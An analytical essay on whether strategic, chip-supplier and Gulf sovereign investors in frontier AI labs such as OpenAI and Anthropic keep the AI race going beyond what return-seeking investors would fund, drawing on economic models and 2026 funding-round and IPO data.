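# Strategic and Sovereign Investors in Frontier AI, and Whether Their Money Prolongs the Race

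## Who the investors are and what makes their money strategic

A frontier lab develops the most capable general AI models. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and xAI (which Elon Musk founded and later folded into his rocket company, SpaceX) all grew with money from outside investors. Their competitors Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are funded by their parent companies' profits. Some of the outside money comes from venture funds and asset managers, who want their shares to rise in value. Much of it comes from cloud companies and chipmakers that sell to the labs, from the Japanese group SoftBank, and from funds owned by Gulf states. These investors may want something besides a return on their shares, and people disagree about whether their money makes the labs compete harder, or for longer, than they otherwise would.

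### Why the labs need outside money

A lab pays for a model before the model earns anything. Training, the computation that fits a model to its data, takes thousands of specialized chips, and the lab needs more chips afterwards to answer its users. When Microsoft first invested in the company, OpenAI (2019) explained that its work required "a lot of capital for computational power" and that building a product to cover the costs would have meant changing its focus. The sums then were small by later standards. In an April 2024 interview quoted in the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put the cost of models then in training at close to $1 billion and expected it to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

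Revenue has since become very large, but the labs still need capital. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported sales of $2 billion a month. Two months later Anthropic (2026) put its run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, above $47 billion. Yet PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, counted $126.8 billion of capital that Anthropic had deployed without any cumulative free cash flow, meaning that over its life the company had not taken in more cash than it spent. This is partly due to growth, since a lab that expects more customers next year has to secure computing power for them now. The need for capital therefore depends partly on the pace a lab chooses. A lab that served only its present customers with its present models would presumably need much less.

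Investors mostly supply this capital in return for equity, meaning shares that gain value if the company prospers and whose holders are paid last if it fails. A private company sells new shares in funding rounds, in which one or more lead investors settle the price and others join them. The price per share times the number of shares gives the company's valuation, which is called "post-money" when it includes the new cash. OpenAI's March 2026 round raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, so the buyers were to own about 14% of the company (122/852). The remaining $730 billion was the value of the existing owners' shares at the new price, not cash raised in the round.

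Investors often pay their share of an announced round in tranches, instalments that may depend on conditions. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI's $122 billion round, but according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of it depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Because payment is delayed, the same dollars can be counted in two announcements. Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026 included about $15 billion that hyperscalers, the largest cloud providers, had already promised.

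A backer can also help without handing over money at first, by guaranteeing someone else's debt. Because the backer promises to pay if the borrower can't, lenders will lend more, or more cheaply. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, put the chipmaker Nvidia's credit guarantees at $118 billion, most of it for a single data center project in Ohio. Such guarantees don't appear in funding rounds, but they may matter as much as an investment to what a lab can build.

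### Financial, strategic and sovereign investors

A financial investor gains only through the value of its stake. A strategic investor also expects an outside benefit, meaning a gain separate from the stake, such as sales, market share or political leverage.

*A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) models a start-up's choice between a strategic investor and an independent venture fund. The choice depends on how the start-up's product relates to the strategic investor's own. If the two are complements, so that success for one brings business to the other, the start-up does best to take the strategic investor's money. If they are mild substitutes, the founder prefers the independent fund, because the strategic investor has a reason to hold the company back. The big cloud providers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, fit neither case neatly, because a successful lab brings business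 to their data centers but also competes with the AI models they develop themselves.

The outside benefit can look larger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, which then buys $8 billion of its chips. If the lab would have bought $6 billion of those chips anyway, the investment brought about only $2 billion of the sales. Additionality is the share of the outside benefit that would not have arisen without the investment, in this case a quarter. A chipmaker that already sells to nearly everyone may appear to get a huge outside benefit but have little additionality.

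A sovereign investor is a fund or company that a state owns or controls. "Strategic" describes an investor's motive, and a state fund's motive can be as purely financial as any pension manager's. *What is a Sovereign Wealth Fund?*, from the funds' international forum (IFSWF), summarizes the official definition, under which a sovereign wealth fund belongs to a government, holds some foreign financial assets and invests for financial objectives. The funds wrote that definition themselves in 2008, so it is better evidence of how they want to be seen than of how each one behaves. Some do appear to fit it. Singapore's state fund, which led an Anthropic round in February 2026, calls itself a "global institutional investor" and emphasizes that it backs companies throughout their life (GIC, 2026).

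An investor's corporate ownership does not establish its motive either. Corporate venture capital (CVC) is investment in young companies by an operating company instead of a venture fund. *Corporate Venture Capital* (2008), from the US standards agency NIST, contrasts it with independent venture capital, whose sole objective is financial return. But GV, the venture arm that Google set up, told a 2019 Global Corporate Venturing survey that it too cared only about returns. Only 6% of corporate units had the same mandate. Most mix strategic and financial aims. *Resolving Muddled Objectives in Corporate Venture Capital*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, rated 59 of the most active units on separate scales for strategic and financial priorities, using both their declared aims and their actual investments.

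Investors in AI should be treated the same way, because their stated reasons are incomplete and sometimes misleading. One cloud provider said publicly that separate teams decided on its investment in a lab and negotiated the lab's cloud spending. FTC staff, who obtained internal documents from the companies, concluded that several of them may have seen the investment and the spending as linked. One provider had listed a large commitment to its cloud service first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. These documents are better evidence than a press release, though they cover only three partnerships and end in September 2024, and a list of reasons does not show how much each one mattered.

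OpenAI calls Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank "strategic partners", but it names MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi launched, in the same sentence as the private equity firm TPG and the asset manager T. Rowe Price. The terms of a deal and the investor's conduct tell an outsider more than these labels do about whether the money is strategic. The relevant tests are whether the lab has to buy from the investor, whether the investor gets early access to models or a data center in its home country, and whether it would pay a price that financial investors refuse. The price test is the most informative but the hardest to apply, because both kinds of investor bought at the same announced valuation in the 2026 rounds.

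### The investors

Microsoft runs the Azure cloud and builds OpenAI's models into its own products, including the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. It was OpenAI's main early corporate backer and has since also invested in Anthropic.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic before becoming the largest investor in OpenAI's 2026 round. OpenAI announced a commercial partnership with Amazon together with the first stage of that funding.

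Google owns shares in Anthropic and supplies it with cloud computing and Google-designed chips. It also owns Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude.

Nvidia designs the chips on which OpenAI runs all its training and most of its other computing. It has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also supports neoclouds, smaller companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. When a seller invests in its customers, lends to them or guarantees their debts, it is providing vendor financing. Critics call this circular financing, and Osmonbekov reports that it has raised the question of whether Nvidia is paying for the demand for its own chips.

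SoftBank is a Tokyo investment group led by its founder, Masayoshi Son, and the majority owner of the chip designer Arm. Among the frontier labs, it has invested in OpenAI, with which it also develops data centers. What SoftBank gains beyond the return on its investment is harder to identify than what a cloud provider gains, since a lab pays its cloud provider every month for computing.

MGX's founding partners are Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and G42, an AI company from the same emirate. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) lists MGX's investments in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, along with the purchase of a data center company and a plan for a large computing site in France. A spokesperson cited an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic and an attractive average purchase price, as a financial investor would, and MGX's first fund also manages money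 from outside investors. But the data centers and the founding partners suggest a purpose beyond financial returns.

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, is Saudi Arabia's main sovereign fund. It is connected to the frontier labs through other companies. Humain, an AI company that PIF launched in 2025, and Kingdom Holding, in which PIF has a minority stake, have both backed xAI.

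The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) invests the surplus of a gas-rich state. It joined Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, which MGX co-led (Anthropic, 2026), and has also backed xAI.

Investors commonly back rival labs. By early June 2026, Fortune (2026) had named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's backers, and all except Google also had a stake in OpenAI. An investor in rival labs does not need a particular one to win. A chipmaker profits when both labs keep buying chips, and a state fund may want a share in whichever lab succeeds. But when one lab gains at the other's expense, an investor in both loses on one stake what it gains on the other, which might be a reason to prefer less intense competition.

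### From Microsoft's first investment to Anthropic's listing

The sums grew from one company's $1 billion to rounds many times that size in about seven years.

- July 2019: Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider.
- January 2023: two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft (2023) announced a third, multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. The second had come in 2021.
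- 2023 and 2024: Google and Amazon bought into Anthropic. FTC staff put the publicly reported totals at $2.55 billion and $8 billion.
- February 2026: Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.
- March 2026: OpenAI closed its $122 billion round. Most of the money came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.
- May 2026: Anthropic raised $65 billion at $965 billion. Financial investors led the round, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined it.
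- November 19, 2026: Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange. It sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported a closing price of about $97.

A public listing lets more people fund a lab, and it sets a share price every trading day, so outsiders can see when financial investors change their minds. It does not push out strategic and sovereign investors, and MGX bought more Anthropic shares in the offering.

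### Racing, and two ways to prolong it

A lab is racing when its rivals' pace leads it to spend and release faster than it otherwise would. Fast spending alone doesn't prove that a lab is racing, because a company with more demand than it can meet would expand even without rivals. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the spending is due to competition and how much to demand. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI referred to both when it wrote that leadership would go to those "who can scale infrastructure fast enough to meet demand".

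The claim that strategic money "prolongs" the race can mean either that labs spend more at a given time than they would with financial investors alone, or that they keep spending after financial investors would have stopped. If financial investors would give a lab $20 billion a year for three years and then nothing, a strategic investor who added $10 billion in each of those years would make the race more intense but not longer. A strategic investor who waited until the fourth year and then gave $20 billion would make it longer.

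Extra spending due to strategic investors can be detected during a boom, if one can work out what the labs would have raised without them. Whether strategic investors keep spending after financial investors leave can be seen only once that happens, and financial investors were still buying in the large rounds of 2026. Arping and Falconieri (2009), in *Strategic versus Financial Investors*, give some reason to expect continued spending. They argue that an investor's strategic objectives can weaken its commitment to end projects that perform badly. But their model covers contracts with start-ups, and nobody has yet seen a frontier lab lose its financial backers and keep its strategic ones.

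There are three competing views of the effect of this money. The first is that strategic and sovereign investors keep the labs racing beyond what return-seeking investors would fund. The second is that return-seeking investors would have provided the money anyway, so its source changes little. The third is that strategic money is fragile and its withdrawal would deepen a bust.

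## The view that strategic money keeps the race going beyond what returns justify

When a lab buys more computing from a cloud provider that owns part of it, the provider earns the revenue, and its stake in the lab gains value if the extra computing makes the lab more valuable. A conventional venture investor presses a company to keep its infrastructure costs down. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this discipline "disappears entirely" when the investor also supplies the infrastructure, because it has no reason to limit the spending. High spending then helps to justify a higher valuation in the next funding round, which later investors take as their starting point.

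Grogan's main example is Amazon, which sold Anthropic chips and cloud services while the $8 billion it had invested grew to a reported $60.6 billion by February 2026. Amazon estimated that value partly with its own models, but if the figure is even roughly right, a financial investor with no cloud business would have been very happy with the same stake. Amazon gained from both the sales and the stake, but that doesn't mean it made an investment others would have refused. Grogan also expected the arrangement to collapse, and Anthropic's valuation has more than tripled since he wrote in March 2026.

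Others make the same kind of claim about chipmakers and states. Kahn (2025) reported that investors were uneasy about Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI, its own customer. James Kisner, an equity analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed in November 2026, said that Nvidia had all kinds of incentives to "fuel the fire" as long as it had the cash, because the stock market had rewarded it for doing so. The newsletter article *The Gulf States Aren't Diversifying Away From Oil* argues that Gulf funds want strategic position over decades and can wait longer for returns than private investors can. The funds are large enough to wait (the article puts Saudi Arabia's PIF at nearly $900 billion), but their size doesn't show that they would.

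Nobody appears to have argued the whole case in one place. It has to show that investors who benefit in ways beyond the return on their investment provide money others would refuse, that this money supports labs that would otherwise have slowed down or closed, and that keeping those labs going makes the race faster or longer. Economists have worked out several of these steps for start-ups, banks and price wars, mostly before frontier labs existed. Together, these steps make a stronger case than any the view's proponents have published, though nobody has tested how well they fit together.

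### When an investor pays

A financial investor should pay when the expected value of the stake at least covers the cheque. "Expected" means averaged over good and bad outcomes according to how likely each one is. A strategic investor adds the outside benefit, but only the part that depends on its paying. Let C be the cheque, V the expected value of the stake, B the outside benefit and a its additionality, a fraction between 0 and 1. Then:

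- a financial investor pays if V ≥ C;
- a strategic investor pays if V + aB ≥ C.

Suppose a lab wants $10 billion and offers shares worth $8 billion in expectation. A financial investor refuses, because on average it would lose $2 billion. A chip seller expects the lab to spend $6 billion of the money on its chips. If the seller keeps 70% of that after the cost of making the chips, it earns $4.2 billion. The stake and the profit are together worth $12.2 billion, so the seller accepts. It would accept a stake worth as little as $5.8 billion.

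The lab might instead have offered the financial investor more shares. If spending the $10 billion makes the lab at least $10 billion more valuable, some number of shares will satisfy a financial investor without hurting the existing owners. In that case the chip seller has given the lab a better price, but the lab could have raised the money without it. The view holds only if spending the $10 billion adds less than that to the lab's value, say $8 billion. Then no share price is acceptable to both the new investor and the existing owners if they care only about financial returns, and the project goes ahead only because the seller values the chip orders.

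A lab has its own reasons to take such money. In Arping and Falconieri's summary, Hellmann argues for a complementary investor because a start-up needs support from its backer. A strategic investor can also accept a lower return on the stake itself, so the founders give up less. On this account the deal is efficient for both companies. The profit the investor makes as a seller is as real as a gain on shares, so the money isn't wasted just because the stake alone fails to repay it. Anyone who calls the investment excessive has to point to a harm to others, such as the danger of developing AI too fast.

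### How much of the benefit comes from investing

The seller in the example counted all $4.2 billion as a gain from investing. It needs $2 billion of that to make up for the overpriced stake, so additionality must exceed about 48% (2/4.2). Below that level, the seller does better by keeping its cash and selling to the lab like any other supplier.

Additionality can be close to zero when chips are scarce, because a seller with more orders than chips would have sold the same chips to another buyer. Its investment then changes who gets the chips but not how many it sells. Stan (2026) writes in *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* that a lack of money and local permission to build now holds back data centers more than a lack of chips. If so, an extra dollar of funding should add more sales than it would when chips are scarce. But three months later, in November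 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's suppliers were "working feverishly to build more" and might need capital, according to Osmonbekov. If supply was still that tight, Nvidia could have sold many of the chips a funded lab bought to someone else.

The resulting sales can also be larger than the investment. Lenders typically won't finance the full cost of a neocloud's chips, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, explains that Nvidia's equity helps cover the rest. If a bank lends another $30 billion because of a $10 billion equity investment, and the borrower spends 60% of the total on chips, the seller receives $24 billion in orders. Only about 12% of the profit on those orders then needs to be additional. The table shows variations on the original example, in billions of dollars.

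| Situation | Value of stake | Sales | Margin | Additionality | Stake plus extra profit | Is it worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sale is extra | 8 | 6 | 70% | 100% | 12.2 | Yes |
| Half the sales are extra | 8 | 6 | 70% | 50% | 10.1 | Barely |
| Chips are scarce | 8 | 6 | 70% | 0% | 8.0 | No |
| The seller has half the margin | 8 | 6 | 35% | 80% | 9.7 | No |
| The cheque brings in a $30 billion loan | 8 | 24 | 70% | 20% | 11.4 | Yes |

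The calculation counts only present sales. Quartz describes Nvidia's biggest customers as companies that would like to be able to do without its chips. Nvidia may therefore want scarce chips to go to labs and neoclouds that have no in-house chips, because those buyers are more likely to return, even if it earns nothing extra this year. This benefit could have high additionality, but outsiders can hardly measure it.

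A government's outside benefit can't be calculated from a profit margin, but the same question of additionality applies, which is whether the government would get the benefit without investing. According to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), Gulf funds supplied American technology companies with capital for about two decades and got little technology or industrial capacity at home in return. The Gulf states now want the data centers and chips themselves. If a government could get those by buying chips and offering cheap power, its stake in a lab adds little. If American companies or officials expect the investment as part of the deal, additionality may be high.

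### Why a funder keeps paying

The funding rule covers a single investment, but to prolong a race, a funder has to invest again after the lab has disappointed it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a similar pattern in socialist economies, where firms expected the state to cover their losses and so gave little attention to profit. Most explanations were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a funder interested only in profit can also end up refinancing a disappointing project.

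In their model, a funder can't tell at the start whether a project is good or poor. A good project takes one stage to complete, and a poor one takes two. Suppose each stage costs $10 billion and a poor project is worth $15 billion when complete. Nobody would knowingly pay $20 billion for it. But once the first $10 billion is gone, the funder will spend another $10 billion to get $15 billion back, because that cuts its total loss from $10 billion to $5 billion. The founder of a poor project, who benefits only if it is completed, foresees this and therefore asks for funding.

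Spreading the capital over several funders can prevent this. Suppose the first funder runs out of cash and must bring in a second, which can't observe how well the first has monitored the project. The second funder wants a share of the proceeds, so the first has less to gain from careful monitoring and does less of it. The finished project may then be worth only $9 billion. If so, nobody will pay for the second stage. Founders know that poor projects will stop halfway, so they don't start them.

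The model has no outside benefit, but one is easy to add. If the finished project is worth $8 billion, a financial investor stops after the first stage regardless of what it has already spent. A chip seller faces the same choice as in the worked example, and continues if more than 48% of its profit on the orders depends on continuing. An outside benefit can therefore soften a budget constraint that would stay hard with sunk costs alone. Dewatripont and Maskin also argue that a single funder is even less able to stop if it cares about the benefit to society as a whole, not just its own profit, which is closer to a government's position.

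Patient funding isn't always a mistake, though. Dewatripont and Maskin extend the model to slow but highly profitable projects, which small, dispersed funders cut off too early. Large funders keep funding both these projects and poor ones, and the profits can outweigh the losses. A frontier lab that has spent more cash than it has taken in could be either kind of project, and its backers may not know which until much later.

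Arping and Falconieri build the outside benefit into a model of this kind from the start. Suppose a lab puts in $10 billion of its own and needs $30 billion from an investor. Selling the assets halfway through the project would recover $35 billion, and with a financial investor the lab would have a 50% chance of success. A financial investor must expect to get its $30 billion back. Since it can recover that much by stopping the project, the founders believe its threat to stop if they perform badly.

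The case is different for a strategic investor that also gains an outside benefit of $20 billion if the lab succeeds. It would have a 50% chance of that benefit, worth $10 billion, even if someone else paid, so it will invest only if it expects at least $40 billion in total, including the outside benefit. Carrying on is then worth more to it than the $35 billion from stopping, even if the founders do somewhat worse than they promised. The founders know this, so the threat to stop is not credible. With these numbers, the threat fails whenever the outside benefit exceeds $10 billion.

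In this model, high additionality makes an investor more eager to fund a lab at the start but also more able to stop later. This counts against the view, which requires an investor that is both eager to fund and unable to stop. An investor that would get only half of the outside benefit if someone else funded the lab has a worse alternative to investing, so it accepts a smaller financial claim for its money. It then has less to lose by stopping, and the outside benefit can reach $20 billion before the threat fails.

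Arping and Falconieri also find that adding a financial investor restores discipline, because the strategic investor then has a smaller stake to protect. Only part of this improvement remains if the strategic investor and the founders can renegotiate between themselves. Since the large rounds of 2026 mixed both kinds of investor, the labs may face stricter budget limits than one would expect from their strategic backers alone. The model is also about founders who might not work hard enough, which is not the concern with frontier labs. For the race, it matters whether the fear of losing a backer would make the labs spend less.

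### Outlasting rivals

A backer's patience also affects the lab's competitors. In *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) model investors who promise to stop funding a company if it performs badly. The promise motivates managers to perform well, but it also gives a richer rival a reason to hurt the company's performance, for instance by cutting prices until the investors leave. Investors can discourage such an attack by funding the company more leniently, but this weakens the managers' incentive to perform, so the best contract balances the two risks.

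*Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) describes a cable television price war in Sacramento in the 1980s. A well-funded newcomer had built a network and started seeking customers. The existing monopolist cut its prices drastically, the newcomer's backers stopped funding it, and the newcomer left the market. If those backers had also been selling it equipment at a large profit, they might have funded it for longer, and the monopolist might have had less reason to start a price war.

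By this logic, rivals would struggle to outlast an AI lab with a rich strategic backer. If every leading lab has one, none can expect to win simply by spending until the others give up, so the race continues. But a purely financial investor may also promise lenient funding, to deter rivals from trying to outspend its lab. Patient funding is therefore weak evidence that an investor gains something beyond its financial return.

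Financial investors may even pay for losses that the company never earns back. Wansley and Weinstein describe how venture funds give a start-up a large sum, which it uses to sell below cost and drive rivals out. The funds then sell their shares to investors who expect high prices and profits later. Chicago School economists had doubted that selling below cost could be profitable, because a dominant company sells more and so loses more than its rivals, the rivals can pause and come back, and high prices later attract newcomers. Since 1993, US courts have required plaintiffs in such cases to show that the company had a realistic chance of recouping its losses. A venture fund can profit even if the company never recoups them, because the fund only needs to sell its shares to someone who believes the company will.

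Uber, the ride-hailing company, is their main example. It raised about $24 billion privately and used it to subsidize riders and drivers. Between January 2015 and February 2020, ride-hailing apps' share of New York's combined taxi and ride-hailing market rose from 12% to 76%. Uber lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it went public and made its first quarterly profit only in 2023. Early backers could sell their shares without waiting for that profit.

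Ordinary venture money kept Uber going through years of losses, which partly undermines the view that strategic money is what prolongs the race. But a venture fund eventually needs someone to buy its shares, whereas a chip seller profits from each order and could keep investing after buyers of shares had disappeared. It's also unclear whether the labs sell below cost. A lab can earn a profit on every customer, spend all of it on the next model and still need outside money.

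Heavy funding prolongs the AI race only if several labs have it. A single lab with far more money than the others might shorten the race by driving them out, as Uber's funding drove out taxi companies.

### From more money to a faster race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason why labs that survive might make each other go faster. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing to devote to research. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have. Each lab therefore gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the danger. When there are more labs, each counts a smaller part of the danger and goes faster.

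This holds if the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same when labs join. If every new lab brings its own danger, each may do less research than before, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. In his main illustration, three labs race from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. They take 18 months, and a common rule would stretch this to 69. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and fitted the intensity of the contest to match, so only the 69 months are a result of the model. The model has no investors, and it assumes that computing power doubles every six months whoever pays for it. It can support the last step of the argument, but separate evidence would have to show that strategic money changes how many labs stay in the race.

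The recent record does not support that claim well. S&P Global (2026) revisited 14 companies that had led generative AI in February 2024 and found that nine had stalled two years later, as measured by valuation growth. Most of those that fell behind had raised no more money or had changed strategy when they couldn't keep up. Investors of all kinds had let much of the field drop out, although newcomers such as xAI overtook the older companies. If any labs have soft budgets, they are the few at the front.

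### Where the argument may fail

Strategic money may only replace financial money. *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class* (Khan, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, said in August 2026 that none of the six financing companies he had called turned down his proposal for an AI infrastructure fund. This suggests that return-seeking money was easy to find. But Nvidia was organizing the fund, and the six companies might have been less willing to join without it. Similarly, The Information reports that cash from large technology companies' investments in OpenAI gave its suppliers' lenders confidence. Strategic money of this kind attracts financial money, so a lab that lost it would lose more than the amount invested.

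Even when a strategic investor displaces a financial one, total funding can rise, because the financial investor may put its money into a rival lab. A high valuation alone is weak evidence that a strategic investor is paying more than returns justify. *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors* (2007) found that start-ups got higher valuations from corporate investors that competed with them, but attributed this to the risk that such an investor would act against the start-up's interests.

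The outside benefit may also be gone by the time financial investors lose interest. Kisner called Nvidia "double exposed", because a slump in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its stakes. Suppose that in a slump the stake in the worked example falls to $5 billion and the margin on chips to 40%. Even if additionality rose to 100%, because unsold chips have no other buyer, the seller would get only $2.4 billion of profit and $7.4 billion altogether, so it would refuse to pay $10 billion. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) predicts that disappointing demand will tighten circular financing and force cuts just when competition intensifies. Support can shrink even in a boom. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, reported that the backstop was cut from $250 billion to under $120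 billion.

Investors who want to protect their position might keep funding AI longer than those who want sales. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) considers the possibility that companies build AI capacity for this defensive reason, in which case much of it may duplicate what others have. An observer quoted in Al Jazeera's *OpenAI's fund raising boom slows amid mounting debt* said the only thing worse than losing money with OpenAI was "being left behind entirely". An investor with that fear may accept a poor return as long as its competitors keep investing. But if one large backer stopped, the others would have less reason to continue.

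A backer may also want its lab to win quickly. Grogan describes two camps, Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. A cloud provider tied to one lab would gain if the other gave up. The camps have since become less distinct, as Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and Amazon in OpenAI. A chipmaker has the clearest interest in a long contest. If two labs merged, the chipmaker would face one large customer with more bargaining power and more reason to design its own chips.

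## The view that return-seeking investors would have paid anyway

If enough investors would buy a lab's shares for the return alone, money from its suppliers and from Gulf states affects who owns the lab but not how fast it can spend. Banning strategic investment would then do little to slow the race.

This view can be true even if Nvidia or Amazon makes large profits from the labs' orders. Those profits may make a supplier more eager to invest in a lab, but on this view the lab could raise the same money from return-seeking investors.

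The labs and their investors usually attribute the 2026 rounds to growth. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, cited the wide adoption of Claude, Verdict reported. Anthropic wrote that it would spend some of the money on computing power to meet growing demand. These statements are weak evidence, because shareholders gain when others believe in the company's prospects. The prices investors paid, the orders they placed and the labs' accounts are more useful.

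### The same shares at the same price

All four firms that led Anthropic's May round invest for financial return. According to Quartz (2026), the co-leads included the asset manager Capital Group and the investment firms Coatue and D1. Verdict also lists Fidelity and Baillie Gifford among the buyers. Pension money often reaches companies through asset managers like these, so it is hard to identify in a list of investors.

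The $15 billion that hyperscalers had promised before the round included $5 billion from Amazon. If those promises fixed a price, the hyperscalers probably paid less per share than the venture funds, because Anthropic's valuation had been rising quickly. Either way, there is no sign that they paid more.

Financial investors who paid the same price as strategic investors wanted some shares at that price, but they might not have bought all of them. Suppose a lab sells $100 billion of shares at $10 each, and suppliers buy $70 billion of them. Without the suppliers, financial investors might have put in the full $100 billion only at $7 a share. The suppliers' demand would then have raised the price by more than 40%. This is a bigger concern for OpenAI's March round, where strategic investors supplied most of the money, than for Anthropic's in May. Ruling it out requires knowing how many more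 shares financial investors would have bought at the same price. A private round rarely reveals that, but a public offering gives some idea.

### Demand for Anthropic's shares in November

Two days before its shares began trading, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million of them at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It eventually offered 980 million at $83. The banks that ran the sale also bought all 147 million extra shares they had an option on at that price, which they would normally do only if the shares traded higher. Anthropic (2026) reported a total of $93.5 billion including these extra shares, while the record $81.3 billion reported by CBS News excluded them.

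By November 12, investors had ordered about six times the shares on offer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Four days later, orders had reached nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Pereira's *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer*. *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) warned that such orders are nonbinding and padded. Investors in a popular offering often ask for more shares than they want because they expect the banks to fill only part of their order. But even a quarter of the nearly $500 billion in orders, if genuine, would have covered the whole sale, including the $26.0 billion of shares that seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought privately.

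Those suppliers, among them Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, also paid $83 a share and provided about 22% of the combined $119.5 billion. Pereira reports that their shares carry no votes and can't be sold until Anthropic registers them. The suppliers paid the same price as the public for a slightly worse share, which may mean they expected more than the return on it. Anthropic could apparently have sold the same shares to the public, so it may have wanted the suppliers as shareholders for reasons other than money, such as access to scarce chips.

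Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed the first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price. US stock indexes hit seven-month lows around the same time (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so a rising market doesn't explain the gain.

Reports of Anthropic's valuation differ because they use different share counts. Bhuiyan's figure of $1.3 trillion at the closing price implies about 13 billion shares. Constantin's figure of more than $2 trillion at the opening price implies about 18 billion, presumably including shares that employees and others have yet to receive. At about 18 billion shares, the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

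Public investors would not have paid any price, since expectations had earlier been closer to $2 trillion. Private investors, at least, also had less appetite for OpenAI than for Anthropic. That autumn OpenAI wanted up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By November 6 it had raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), and the buyers included SoftBank and MGX. Six days later the total was $15 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in Sandqvist's *Anthropics IPO sexfaldigt övertecknad* (2026). The round should have been easy to fill if financial investors had been as eager to buy OpenAI's shares as Anthropic's, although it was still open and some investors may have been saving their cash for Anthropic's listing.

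Even if financial investors would have funded Anthropic without strategic or sovereign money, that money may still be prolonging the race by keeping Anthropic's main rival close behind.

### Whether revenue supports the prices

The two labs' results for the third quarter of 2026 help explain the difference in demand. Anthropic's results come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Most of OpenAI's come from *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026), which summarizes reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. The adjusted margins leave out some costs. Anthropic's excludes stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations.

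| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Run-rate revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of September) |
| Valuation in November | about $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Valuation divided by run-rate revenue | about 18 | 25 |

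Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. It made a small operating loss, mainly because it bought computing power at short notice, which cost much more than power under its long contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rise in value of its convertible notes (loans that turn into shares). An investor who expected growth to continue could reasonably overlook both losses.

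The price still requires a lot of growth. If an investor who buys at $1.5 trillion wants 15% a year for five years, the company must be worth about $3 trillion at the end, ignoring any new shares. If investors then pay 25 times annual profit, it has to earn $120 billion a year. A 15% margin on $81 billion of revenue gives about $12 billion, so profit has to grow tenfold, or by nearly 60% a year. That is much slower than Anthropic's recent growth, but the company has also committed to $895.4 billion of spending, about 11 years of revenue at October's rate. Lower prices and contract discounts had already cost it some $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

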